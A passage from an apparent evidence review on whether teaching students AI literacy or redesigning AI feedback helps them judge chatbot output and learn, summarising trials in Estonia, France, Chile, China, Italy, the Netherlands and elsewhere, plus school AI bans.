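| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Good decisions out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The text nearly doubled the share of right answers that students rejected, a statistically significant increase with an effect size of 0.78. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell, but not significantly (d = 0.25). With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so they don't justify the unqualified claim in the paper's title that the lesson does not reduce overreliance.

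The exclusions probably made the text look more effective than it was. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, but they report no such rule for the shorter one. Students who skim a text may also skim ChatGPT's solutions, so the full-text group probably lost some of its most careless members.

Some students who rejected right answers may have done so because they wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, not because they distrusted ChatGPT. To try a puzzle alone, they first had to decline ChatGPT's answer. The researchers left that answer out of the remaining choices, so students could no longer give it even if they solved the puzzle correctly. Advice on using ChatGPT wisely could well encourage students to try things for themselves, which most maths teachers would welcome but which counts as under-reliance in this experiment.

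Students who read the full text felt that they had learned more about how ChatGPT works (by 0.70 SD) and how to use it (by 0.76 SD). They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, though the text discussed them at some length. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about them. If so, the students who accepted the −200 grams needed to look for the mistake rather than be told that ChatGPT makes them.

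The text didn't make students take longer over their decisions, which averaged about 1.6 minutes in both groups. Taking longer might not have helped much anyway. Students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but students who spent longer on its right answers also rejected more of them (0.35).

Psychologists have found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes sometimes distrust it even when it is right. Puppart and Aru doubt that this explains their result, because students who distrusted ChatGPT should also have rejected its wrong answers more often. But the students did reject slightly more wrong answers, and the sample is too small to rule out a much larger increase. General wariness still seems the most likely explanation, along with some students' wish to solve the puzzles themselves.

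### Two hours in a French classroom

Clerc and colleagues tested a much longer lesson on younger students, aged 13 to 15, at a middle school in France. In the first part of a two-hour workshop, students learned how LLMs generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why fluent writing doesn't mean they are correct. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot replies.

After that, students practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer. They tried it, judged the reply, and rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

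Two days later, students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them in. Each came with a suggested prompt, but students didn't know that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. They chose whether to use the prompt or write their own, judged whether the chatbot's reply was correct, asked follow-up questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

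| | Attended the workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average mark for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest difference was in follow-up questions, with an effect size of 0.80. Among workshop students who had accepted a poor prompt, asking follow-up questions was associated with answers that scored about 5 points higher out of 20, while the other students gained nothing from asking. The workshop may have taught students what to ask, but the researchers couldn't check because they didn't collect the conversations, to protect students' privacy.

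Workshop students also seemed better at rewriting prompts. When students without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers were on average 4.3 points worse than when they kept it. Workshop students showed no such drop. Lessons that only encourage students to distrust what they are given could therefore make their answers worse, since a student who rejects something good has to be able to replace it.

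The improvement in final marks was modest, at about 0.3 SD, and students had the chatbot throughout. Clerc and colleagues did not test them without it, and they acknowledge that the marks therefore can't show whether the workshop helped anyone learn science. The trial by Ates included an unaided test, but none of its groups used AI without training.

The comparison between the groups is also weaker than in a randomised trial. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and had no earlier measure of science ability, so the workshop classes may have been better at science from the start. The analysis allowed for each student making several decisions, but not for classmates sharing teachers and lessons, and this omission can make differences look more certain than they are.

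Absences are another problem. The study took place at the end of the school year, and 27 students, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the session two days later. The other classes had only one session to attend. If the less committed students stayed away, the workshop group would have looked better even if the workshop had taught them nothing. The analysis also excluded another 19 students who hadn't finished all six problems.

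### More careful or just more suspicious?

Subtracting the share of bad suggestions accepted from the share of good ones gives each group's discrimination, here in percentage points.

| | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
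| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

Instruction was associated with lower acceptance of both good and bad material, but in different proportions. Among the Estonian students who read the full text, acceptance was 18 points lower for right answers and 7 points lower for wrong ones. Among the French workshop students, it was 5 points lower for good prompts and 15 points lower for poor ones. Students who had only become more cautious in general would also accept less of both.

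These figures suggest that the Estonian text made students worse at telling good AI output from bad and that the French workshop made them better, though neither conclusion is secure. Puppart and Aru did not test the difference in this ability for statistical significance, but judging by how widely scores varied, a 10.5-point gap between groups of 19 and 17 students could easily be due to chance.

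In France, the fall in acceptance was statistically significant for poor prompts (p = .022) but not for good ones (p = .385). However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = .228), and one effect can be significant and another not even when they are about the same size. If the workshop had lowered acceptance of both kinds of prompt equally, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 23% of such studies. The index of discrimination, d′, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, and this difference was not significant either (p = .150).

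The evidence is better for how students judged the chatbot's replies. Both groups were, rightly, more likely to call a reply correct when it came from a good prompt. This tendency was stronger among workshop students, by a factor of about 2.5 in the odds, a significant difference (p = .012). But Clerc and colleagues measured this only where students had accepted the suggested prompt, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of replies. They also assumed that poor prompts led to poor replies. Their checks supported this in general, but without the conversations they couldn't tell whether a particular student had judged a particular reply correctly.

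Judging a prompt is also very different from judging an answer. The suggested prompts came from the researchers, so a student who accepted a poor one wasn't believing a false claim from an AI. A student can see that a prompt is missing something by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but usually has to know some of the subject to see that an answer is wrong. A lesson about AI can teach students to check prompts in an afternoon, but it can't teach all the maths, history or science they need to check answers.

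The French students had also practised almost exactly the decision they later faced. The workshop used other subjects, but its central exercise was to decide whether a ready-made prompt would work. The Estonian students read about errors but never practised finding any. Practice may therefore explain the different results, though the lessons also differed in length, the students differed in age, and the tests had little in common.

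Writing better prompts could still improve the feedback students get. A student who asks "Is my essay good?" is likely to get praise, whereas one who asks "Which of my claims about the causes of the Revolution have no evidence?" is likely to get an answer they can check. The French results suggest that students can learn to notice the difference quickly, and to ask again when the first reply is too general. They don't show whether students would notice when a specific comment is wrong.

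Making students more cautious without improving their judgement would do more harm with most AI feedback than the Estonian results suggest. Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, but only 7% of GPT-4's comments on the Munich statistics exam were. If students had accepted and rejected 100 such comments at the same rates as in the Estonian experiment, those who had read only the introduction would have made about 78 good decisions, and those who had read the full text about 62. Students may treat comments on their own work quite differently from answers to puzzles, but a lesson that leads them to ignore a third of the sound comments they receive would be worthwhile only if it prevented some serious mistakes.

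### A larger trial in Chongqing

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial that could answer several of these questions. It involved 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Xiong grouped the classes by teacher, then randomly assigned each class within a group to receive generative AI, a decision-making procedure called TRACE, both, or neither.

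TRACE has five steps: define the decision, review the evidence and how uncertain it is, assess the alternatives, clarify the criteria, then act and update. Students practised it on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute lessons. The prompts for each step got shorter each week so that students would learn to manage without them.

Afterwards, students took two main tests. In one, they worked through a new decision with neither AI nor TRACE, an unaided test that the French study lacked. In the other, the two groups that had trained with AI judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or relied on too little information. To get credit, students had to respond to the advice appropriately, reach a suitable final judgement and give an adequate explanation. Students who rejected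 everything or spotted problems only by luck would therefore do badly.

Xiong does not appear to have published the results yet. When they appear, readers will have to allow for the trial's late registration on 30 August 2026, months after Xiong collected the data. Researchers normally register a trial before it starts, so that others can see they didn't choose their main outcomes after looking at the results. Xiong states in the registration that an internal plan had already specified the two main outcomes, and that the answer key for the advice test was final by February.

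Students also dropped out unevenly. Of the 120 students assigned to each group, 114 with AI and TRACE took the advice test, compared with 103 with AI alone. If the 17 students missing from the AI-only group were mostly weak, that group would look better than it should, and the trial would understate any benefit of TRACE. The test's single score for appropriate reliance could also hide the pattern seen in Estonia, so separate acceptance rates for sound and flawed advice would be the most informative result.

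## Does teaching students how to use AI raise what they learn?

Teaching students how to study with AI may help them learn, but the best evidence comes from a single trial at a Chilean university, where students scored higher on a final exam after receiving three emails of advice and ready-made prompts. A laboratory experiment with written guidance found no overall gain, and there appears to be no published trial showing how a full AI literacy course affects students' unaided work.

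The Estonian and French studies measured how students judged AI answers and prompts, not how much they learned about a subject.

### Two sets of emails in Chile

Gallegos ran two randomised trials in one econometrics course at a selective university between August and December 2025. The course taught students to apply statistics to economic data, and they had to pass it to start their master's. Gallegos built a study assistant within ChatGPT, using lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. Every student could use it for free, whichever emails they received.

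Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. One email showed a sample question about how to interpret the constant in a regression, along with the assistant's answer.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose about half of the students to receive three different emails. Each contained a prompt to paste into the assistant:

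- The first asked it to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask three diagnostic questions and guide the student step by step. It would then set a similar exercise and correct the student's attempt.
- The second asked for five exam-style exercises without solutions. The assistant would correct the student's answers one at a time, explain mistakes in two lines and set a similar exercise.
- The third asked it to solve an exercise, then list common mistakes, check its own answer and say which part might be wrong.

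The second prompt is a good example of AI-generated feedback, because the student has to attempt each exercise before the assistant comments.

| | Encouragement, before the midterm | Guidance, before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, without the emails | 51% | 49% |
| Increase in use with the emails | 11 points | 11 points |
| Effect on exam grade | 0.05 SD (not significant) | 0.22 SD |

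The two sets of emails raised reported use by the same amount, but only the guidance emails clearly raised grades. They also raised the pass rate on the final from 65% to about 77%. (The abstract gives slightly lower figures, a gain of 0.21 SD and 12 percentage points.) Gallegos concludes that learning depends more on how students use the assistant than on whether they use it.

### Was it the guidance?

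The two trials don't clearly show that guidance emails work better than encouragement emails. The confidence interval for the effect of the encouragement emails runs from about −0.17 to 0.28 SD, so they could have worked as well as the guidance emails. If both were equally effective, a gap this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The trials also used different exams, and the final mattered more for students' progress, which may have given them more reason to act on advice.

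It is also unclear how the guidance changed students' behaviour. The assistant didn't record individual use, so Gallegos relied on a short survey attached to the exam. Students who got the guidance were 10 percentage points more likely to report using the assistant largely as a tutor, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But in the comparison group, 62% reported using it this way, even though only 49% said they had used it at all. Some students must have misunderstood one of the questions, or answered about AI in general.

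The results by type of exam question are also puzzling. Gallegos had separate marks for open-response and multiple-choice questions only for the 194 Business students. Their open-response marks rose by 5.0 points and their multiple-choice marks by a negligible 0.4. The larger gain on open-response questions fits the emails' emphasis on working through problems step by step.

However, the other 95 students studied Economics, and their exam had only open-response questions. If the two parts of the Business exam add up to the total mark, Business students gained about 5.3 points. The average gain for all 289 students was 3.5 points, so the Economics students would have gained almost nothing. This calculation is rough and the group is small, but it weakens the case that guidance helps with open-response questions in general.

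Students shared the advice, which probably made it look less effective than it was. In the comparison group, 17% said a classmate had passed it on to them, and another 18% said they had received the emails themselves, perhaps because someone forwarded them. Gallegos estimates that the gain was 0.39 SD for students who saw the advice only because they were on the mailing list. That estimate depends on students correctly remembering whether they had seen the advice.

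Missing students are a smaller concern. The final exam analysis left out about a quarter of the 384 enrolled students, but similar shares were missing from both groups, and the groups had similar backgrounds. The missing students therefore probably don't explain the gain, though the result may not apply to students who left the course early.

A more serious problem is that the emails gave students topics to study. The course's coordinators sent them in the two days before the exam, and the prompts named topics such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions, Probit and Logit. A student could have taken this as a hint about the exam and revised those topics from a textbook instead of using the assistant. Gallegos says that the emails introduced no new course content, but acknowledges that they may have influenced study behaviour directly. Sending the comparison group the same list of topics, with advice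 to practise without AI, would have shown how much the assistant contributed.

### AI literacy or study skills?

The Chilean emails were closer to study-skills coaching than to AI literacy instruction. They didn't cover how an LLM works or how to recognise its mistakes, and students didn't have to write their own prompts. The advice to attempt exercises, get corrections and try again would be just as sensible with a human tutor. It also fits the older research on desirable difficulties, which favours practice over reading answers.

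The third email came closest to AI literacy instruction because it warned students about mistakes and overconfidence. But its prompt asked the assistant to do the checking, so a student could follow the advice without judging anything. Gallegos didn't test whether students got better at noticing errors.

A teacher who wants students to learn econometrics may not care whether the emails count as AI literacy instruction. The emails cost almost nothing, and a gain of 0.22 SD would be well worth having if it holds up elsewhere. In J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, Gallegos cautions that the results may not apply to other subjects or students. The results are also weak support for lessons on how LLMs work, because the emails contained none.

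### Guidance without a gain

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 572 students studied an unfamiliar topic by browsing only, with AI, or with AI and guidance, then took an exam without AI. Access to AI made no overall difference to exam scores.

According to Contractor and Reyes, the written guidance in this experiment stopped some students from pasting questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. If the researchers had measured only how students used AI, the guidance would have looked successful. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, so they may have asked better questions but practised less. The Chilean prompts, by contrast, made practice questions the main activity.

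Franco and colleagues found that guided AI helped women with high grades most, while its effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Dividing students by both gender and grades leaves much smaller groups, so the finding needs confirmation. If it is right, guidance could widen the gap between strong and weak students even when the average stays the same.

Contractor and Reyes found that steering students towards learning raised test scores in four of six trials, but this is also limited evidence about instruction. Only the trials by Gallegos and by Franco and colleagues used written guidance, and only one of those found a gain. The other four changed the chatbot, gave students a set sequence of prompts or required them to take notes. The largest gain of the six, 0.78 SD, came from the set sequence of prompts, in a trial by Hou and colleagues. Gallegos's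 emails also supplied prompts, which may have mattered more to students than the advice around them.

### Teaching students to reason about causes

In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes at Bocconi University in Italy to receive ChatGPT with GPT-4o, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training did not teach AI literacy. It was a 12-question game that taught students to link causes to effects, explain why each link holds, and say what would prove it wrong. Students without the training played a similar game with no instruction or feedback.

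Each student then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could attract more alumni. Master's students scored the advice from 1 to 5 on how well it would increase awareness and use of the shop.

ChatGPT raised the mark by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 with neither ChatGPT nor the causal training. The training had no effect or a slightly negative one, and combining it with ChatGPT brought no clear further gain. But trained students explained more often why their ideas would work (by about 0.55 SD) and said more often when those ideas might fail (by about 0.85 SD). Their ideas were also more varied, and access to ChatGPT didn't remove this benefit.

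The training may have achieved more than the marks show, because markers tended to give lower scores to unusual answers and to answers that discussed how an idea could fail. Still, the researchers had told trained students to use the methods they had just learned, so seeing students use them in the same session doesn't show that they would do so unprompted a month later.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes the training as "unrelated to AI". The training didn't teach students how ChatGPT works, when to trust it or how to use it for study. The experiment therefore tests whether a general thinking skill remains useful when students have AI, which is a different and perhaps equally important question.

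The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone learned about marketing. Students in the ChatGPT group could use it while they wrote, and there was no later task without it. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether these students acquired knowledge or just got better output. OpenAI goes beyond this evidence when it says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", because the experiment didn't track how they produced their answers. OpenAI had employed or paid four of the paper's twelve authors, which is a reason to rely on the paper's more cautious account.

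### Lessons that last a semester

Four minutes of reading or three emails may be too little to change how students study. Longer courses could give them time to practise, but the available studies of longer courses are weak.

Kolahdouzipour and Kulavuz-Onal (2026), in *Developing Higher Education Students' Artificial Intelligence (AI) Literacy for Academic Writing*, tried four lessons in a first-year seminar at a US university. Only seven students completed the surveys, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also interviewed the instructor and used a journal one of them had kept. During structured activities, students became more aware of ethical questions, worked with AI more collaboratively and developed more of their own voice as writers. These gains didn't consistently carry over to their independent work.

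A sample of seven students is too small to show how often such lessons fail. But the result is plausible, because the teacher prompts students to compare their own paragraph with a chatbot's, while a student working alone to a deadline has to decide to do that without a reminder.

*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of a Boston University course, which included exams without AI. One of the course's three sections saw nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each. The instructor showed students how to turn a chatbot into a tutor, which programming tasks they might delegate, and how to test models on problems from the course. One session covered the Turkish trial in which students with GPT Base did worse on exams.

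Of the 60 students who attended at least one demonstration and answered the survey, 25 said the sessions had at least somewhat changed how they used AI, while 21 reported no change. Some found the material useful, but others already knew it or thought it had too little to do with the course. Students most often suggested making the demonstrations more useful for coursework.

All sections took the same two midterms on paper, without AI. Among the 105 students who agreed to share their data, 18% of those in the section with demonstrations scored in the top quarter, compared with 35% of those in the other sections. This gap doesn't show that the demonstrations did harm, because students chose their sections, different instructors taught them, and some of the demonstrations came after the second midterm. Geng and colleagues also know of other differences that they can't disclose without risking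 students' privacy, and they consider the comparison uninformative about the demonstrations.

The University of Massachusetts Amherst tried something similar in an economics course with 57 students. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a post by the instructor rojasc, compares two sections with the same teacher, assignments and exams. Students in one section could use AI and had structured training in it, while those in the other had to work without AI and learned other study strategies. The two sections' results on supervised exams did not differ significantly.

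With so few students, the Amherst study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.75 SD or more. It also changed AI access and training at the same time, so if AI made students learn less and the training made them learn more, the two effects could have cancelled out. Measuring the effect of training alone would have required giving both sections access to AI.

Estonia has a much more ambitious national programme, AI Leap, which began in September 2025 and combines AI tools for upper secondary students with training for teachers. There appear to be no published results on whether it improves what students can do without AI. There also appear to be no randomised trials of other course-length AI literacy programmes that report this outcome. National programmes are particularly hard to evaluate because reaching nearly every school at once leaves few untaught students for comparison.

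Such trials are lacking, but they are possible to run. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used supervised, in-person exams to test AI tools that instructors had adapted for their own courses. Researchers could use the same kind of exam to test AI literacy lessons.

### Separating access, training and incentives

A laboratory experiment due to finish on 18 December 2026 should show more clearly whether short lessons in using AI help students learn. Keskar (2026) registered the experiment, in which students learn basic economics and take a closed-book exam, in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*. Keskar plans to recruit 1,000 students, or about 500 if recruitment is difficult, and randomly assign them to four groups.

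| Group | Planned share of students | What a comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | How much students learn without AI |
| AI only | 20% | Compared with no AI, the effect of access |
| AI and training | 20% | Compared with AI only, the effect of training |
| AI, training and a bonus for good prompts | 20% | Compared with training alone, the effect of the bonus |

The training is a 10-minute video. It urges students to use AI to support their own effort and teaches three techniques: giving the AI a role and context, breaking problems into steps, and asking for examples and practice problems. Students then practise improving poor prompts, much as the French students did in their workshop.

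The bonus group could show whether students fail to apply such training because they don't understand it or because they don't want to make the effort. If the video alone changes little but the video with a bonus changes students' prompts, motivation is the more likely obstacle. If prompts improve in both groups but exam scores don't, that would match Franco and colleagues' result. The researchers will have records of what students typed, so they won't have to rely on surveys as Gallegos did.

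Even 1,000 students may not be enough to settle the question. With 200 in each AI group, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 SD, somewhat larger than the gain in Chile. With 100 in each group, the difference would need to be about 0.4 SD. Adjusting for students' earlier grades should help, but a finding of "no significant effect" still might not rule out a useful gain.

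The bonus also rewards students for using the techniques from the video, whether or not those techniques help them learn. A student could earn it by telling the chatbot to act as an economics professor and then asking for the answer.

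## Does redesigning the feedback work better than instructing the student?

Redesigning AI feedback so that students have to use their own judgement has somewhat better evidence than lessons about AI, but no published trial appears to have compared the two directly. A lesson works only if students remember it and choose to apply it, whereas a redesigned task requires their judgement when it matters, for example by making them assess a draft before they see the AI's comments. The best evidence for redesign is still the trial by Ates, in which students who assessed their drafts first later wrote better arguments without AI. The largest study of redesigned feedback provides much less evidence about unaided skill.

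### Three ways to offer AI help

Alsaiari and colleagues compared three versions of AI help on RiPPLE, the platform where students write study materials and review each other's. Their study covered 13,037 students, 70 course offerings and 51,296 multiple-choice questions, flashcards, worked examples and other materials. RiPPLE changed the AI help each semester:

- In the first semester of 2025, students could ask for comments on a draft and got a single list of strengths and suggestions. They could then revise or move on.
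- In the second semester of 2025, students got no comments, but they could click an icon to chat with the AI.
- In the first semester of 2026, students got the same kind of list, and the program asked them to select the suggestions worth pursuing. It then opened a chat about the ones they had chosen. Students could skip these steps.

The table gives estimates adjusted for some students having written several drafts.

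| | Comments shown | Optional chat | Comments to select and discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Revisions per draft | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Students' confidence in their work (out of 5) | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Classmates' rating of the work (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

Uptake was much higher when students had to select suggestions, but they still left most drafts unchanged. They selected suggestions for 63% of drafts and edited only 28.9% (before adjustment), so they did not edit more than half of the drafts for which they had selected suggestions.

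Students opened the optional chat for only about 1% of drafts. This version produced no AI comments for students to reject, so the 0.1% reflects how rarely they asked for help inside RiPPLE, though some may have been asking ChatGPT in another tab.

Alsaiari and colleagues also counted uptake differently in each version. In early 2025, when the program simply showed the comments, a draft counted only if editing was the student's next step. In 2026, when students had to select suggestions, any later edit counted. If a student read the comments, then noticed a problem on the self-assessment page and went back to fix it, the draft would have counted only in 2026. The number of revisions is a fairer comparison, and it also favours the 2026 version. Neither measure shows whether an edit followed the AI's suggestion.

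Using successive cohorts makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. The 2026 students took different course offerings and had another year's experience of AI. The model also changed from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, so students may have acted on more comments because the comments were better. If RiPPLE had randomly assigned students within one semester, the groups would have differed only by chance and in the help they got.

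Classmates rated the 2026 materials 0.14 points higher than materials from the semester when students only saw comments. But materials from the optional-chat semester, when hardly anyone used the AI, also scored 0.05 points higher than the comments-only materials. The comments may have done slight harm, but it's more likely that cohorts differ by this much for unrelated reasons. Ratings are also missing for 23% of the 2026 materials, compared with 4% in each earlier semester.

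Higher uptake also doesn't show that students' unaided skill improved. A student who selected two suggestions may have weighed them all or picked the two easiest, and the study didn't test students without the AI. The earlier RiPPLE experiment by Darvishi and colleagues is a reason for caution, because students wrote worse reviews once the platform removed its prompts, even when a self-monitoring checklist replaced them.

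### Trying first, then seeing the AI's version

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study that did randomly assign students. In 2023, 97 graduate students in an online data science course at the University of Michigan each saw a faulty program next to a correct one and wrote a hint to help an imaginary classmate fix it. One group worked alone. A second could click a button at any time to see GPT-4's hint for the same program. The third had to write a hint first, then read GPT-4's and revise their own.

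GPT-4 wrote its own hint rather than commenting on the student's. Students with the button had something close to an answer they could copy, while those who had to wait could compare GPT-4's hint with their own attempt. The trial is therefore about when to show students a model answer, which is similar to the question of when to give them feedback.

| | Alone | AI on demand | AI after a first attempt |
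|---|---|---|---|
| Final hints that identified none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Typical time, first week | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Typical time, second week | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Score on test at end of course (out of 10) | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

In a trial by Singh and colleagues, students who saw the AI's hint after a first attempt wrote significantly better hints than students who worked alone, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Students with AI on demand had an advantage of 0.75 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The two AI groups did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that making students wait for the hint was better than giving it on demand.

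The test scores are consistent with an early answer replacing practice. Students with AI on demand scored about a point lower than the others, while those who had to try first did as well as those who never had AI. But chance could easily produce these differences. Only 62 students took the test, partly because a mistake in the syllabus made it look optional, and the comparison used 55 of them. With 15 to 20 students in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 SD or more.

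Writing their own hint first didn't protect students from the AI's weaknesses. After reading GPT-4's hint, about half of the students improved theirs, but 39% made at least one harmful change, such as giving away the whole solution. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned it. Most students in both AI groups also missed a simple rounding error that GPT-4 had missed.

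The extra effort may not last, either. Students who had to write two hints spent more than twice as long as the others in the first week but only slightly longer in the second. They may have become more efficient, or they may have learned to rush the first hint to see the AI's, which would make the required first attempt a formality.

### Prompts about how to study

AI can also help students manage their learning instead of commenting on their work. Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 371 students in grades 7 to 9 (*Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, 2026). Some prompts led students to reflect on how the material could be useful to them, and others encouraged strategies for learning it.

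Fütterer, Steinhäuser and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *KI in der Bildung*, a German policy paper with the same lead author. They write that the prompts about personal usefulness helped stabilise how useful students found the material. This result is modest and concerns motivation rather than skill.

Many students in the trial didn't want to use AI for strategies that took effort, and expected it to give them the solution. The policy paper also describes a school project in Baden-Württemberg in which students mostly ended the chat after a single reply. A design that relies on long conversations with an AI could easily fail for this reason.

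### The argument from Delft

Azimi (2026) argues in *AI Literacy over Tool Design* that students' ability to control their own AI use matters more than the tool's design. Azimi, of Delft University of Technology, ran a seven-week pilot with 33 master's students in a data analytics course. Sixteen randomly chosen students used an AI Study Coach during lab sessions, and the other 17 could use any AI they liked.

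The Coach explained results and gave increasingly specific hints, but it didn't write code. Students could have up to 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session. They also had to label any AI-generated code and write a short reflection at the end.

Azimi expected the students with the Coach to learn more. Those students felt more confident than the others, but the two groups had similar assignment scores and similar gains on a ten-question test of concepts. In both groups, students did better if they had made their own rules for using AI, such as building a solution first and using AI only to check it. The students who best understood how the models work scored highest, and all of them had taught themselves this.

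Similar scores in such small groups are weak evidence that design doesn't matter. A simple comparison of 16 students with 17 could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, and Azimi reports no significance tests. The groups also weren't fully separate, since a few students with the Coach looked at classmates' screens when they got stuck. Azimi acknowledges that the results apply only to this Coach, not to guided tools in general.

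The evidence for AI literacy is even weaker, because the course didn't teach it. Students who make rules for themselves may simply be more capable or more conscientious. The marking may also have favoured them, because it gave credit for using AI responsibly as well as correct code and good reasoning.

Azimi interviewed only six students, but the interviews help explain why a sensible design might not work. Several students disliked the limit on hints, and the Coach's records show that many managed it badly. Some used most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones, while others finished with most of theirs unused.

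Students with unrestricted AI said they felt their skills slipping but couldn't stop using the tools because they were so efficient. This is a problem for AI literacy lessons, since these students already knew they depended on AI. Azimi also found that awareness alone didn't change how students worked.

Some students said that using the Coach had led them to ask themselves at home whether a question was worth a hint before putting it to an ordinary chatbot. If that habit lasted, the design would have taught them something they could use anywhere, but the only evidence is a few students' own accounts.

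Azimi also argues that restrictions don't teach self-control, because people learn to regulate themselves by making their own choices. The first physics trial by Dai and colleagues gives this some support, since top students reported less self-regulated learning after weeks of compulsory review. RiPPLE's 2026 version let students choose suggestions or skip the choice, which may avoid this problem but also allows the least motivated students to skip the work.

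### When an ordinary chatbot is one tab away

A school can require a first attempt only in its own software, but a student who finds that tedious can paste the draft into ChatGPT and ask for a better one. In the trials of GPT Tutor and the guided version of ChatGPT, the researchers chose which chatbot each student had. Singh and colleagues warn that habits learned with software designed to slow students down may not carry over to commercial tools.

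The Middlebury trial showed that unrestricted AI isn't always worse than no AI. Contractor and Reyes also found that students with access to AI enjoyed learning more. Restrictions might do little for students who already use chatbots mainly for explanations.

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced study or learning modes, in which their chatbots ask questions and guide the student instead of just answering. These modes resemble the guided chatbots that researchers have tested, but a student can usually switch them off. There is little published evidence on how often students choose a study mode when they could just get the answer, or how much they learn with it.

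*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a related trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, in which 165 students at five UK secondary schools had maths tutoring by chat. Some had human tutors alone, and others had support from LearnLM, a model that Google had adapted for teaching. Students with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. A model adapted for teaching can apparently work well on a tutoring platform, but a student using a study mode at home has no tutor and can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot.

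### Grading the reasoning and supervising exams

Teachers can also change what earns marks. Azimi suggests grading the reasoning behind AI-assisted work and requiring students to think before they consult AI. A history student might hand in a first draft, the AI's comments, and an explanation of which comments they rejected and why. The Delft pilot didn't compare this approach with ordinary marking, so it can't show which works better. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with flawed suggestions, vague explanations revealed careless acceptance. Students' explanations could likewise reveal carelessness that isn't visible in the finished essay, but a chatbot can also write them. A five-minute conversation with each student about the essay would be harder to fake, but would take two and a half hours for a class of 30.

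Trying to catch students who use AI is a poor alternative. Azimi cites a 2023 test of 14 AI detectors, none of which reached 80% accuracy. Detectors and models have changed since then, but a detector would also have to distinguish a student who asked AI for comments from one who asked it for a new essay.

Supervised exams are a much better check on unaided performance than coursework. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review based on 20 causal studies, concludes that the gains students make with AI can weaken or disappear when they take tests without it. A school that marks only coursework might never notice that its students do worse without AI.

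An exam measures overreliance on AI but doesn't necessarily prevent it, since the Turkish students with GPT Base did worse even though every session included an exam. Researchers could test whether supervised exams change how students use AI by randomly varying how much of the course grade depends on those exams.

### Banning AI in schools

The two largest US school districts announced much stricter limits in September 2026. New York City banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). It is too early to know how either policy affects learning.

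The case for a ban is strongest for young children. A child who can't yet write a paragraph is likely to struggle to judge one written by an AI. In a policy paper, Fütterer and colleagues distinguish losing a skill through lack of practice from "skill-skipping", where a student never learns it because AI has always done the work. They consider skill-skipping a particular risk for beginners.

But a district has little control over what students do at home, and the study of a Chinese county found that homework marks rose while exam scores fell. New York's ban also covers the ages at which students on the ALEKS maths platform changed their behaviour least after ChatGPT's release. Depending on the exceptions, bans could also stop teachers from giving students supervised practice with AI feedback, and students would then learn to use it only at home.

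### Testing instruction and design together

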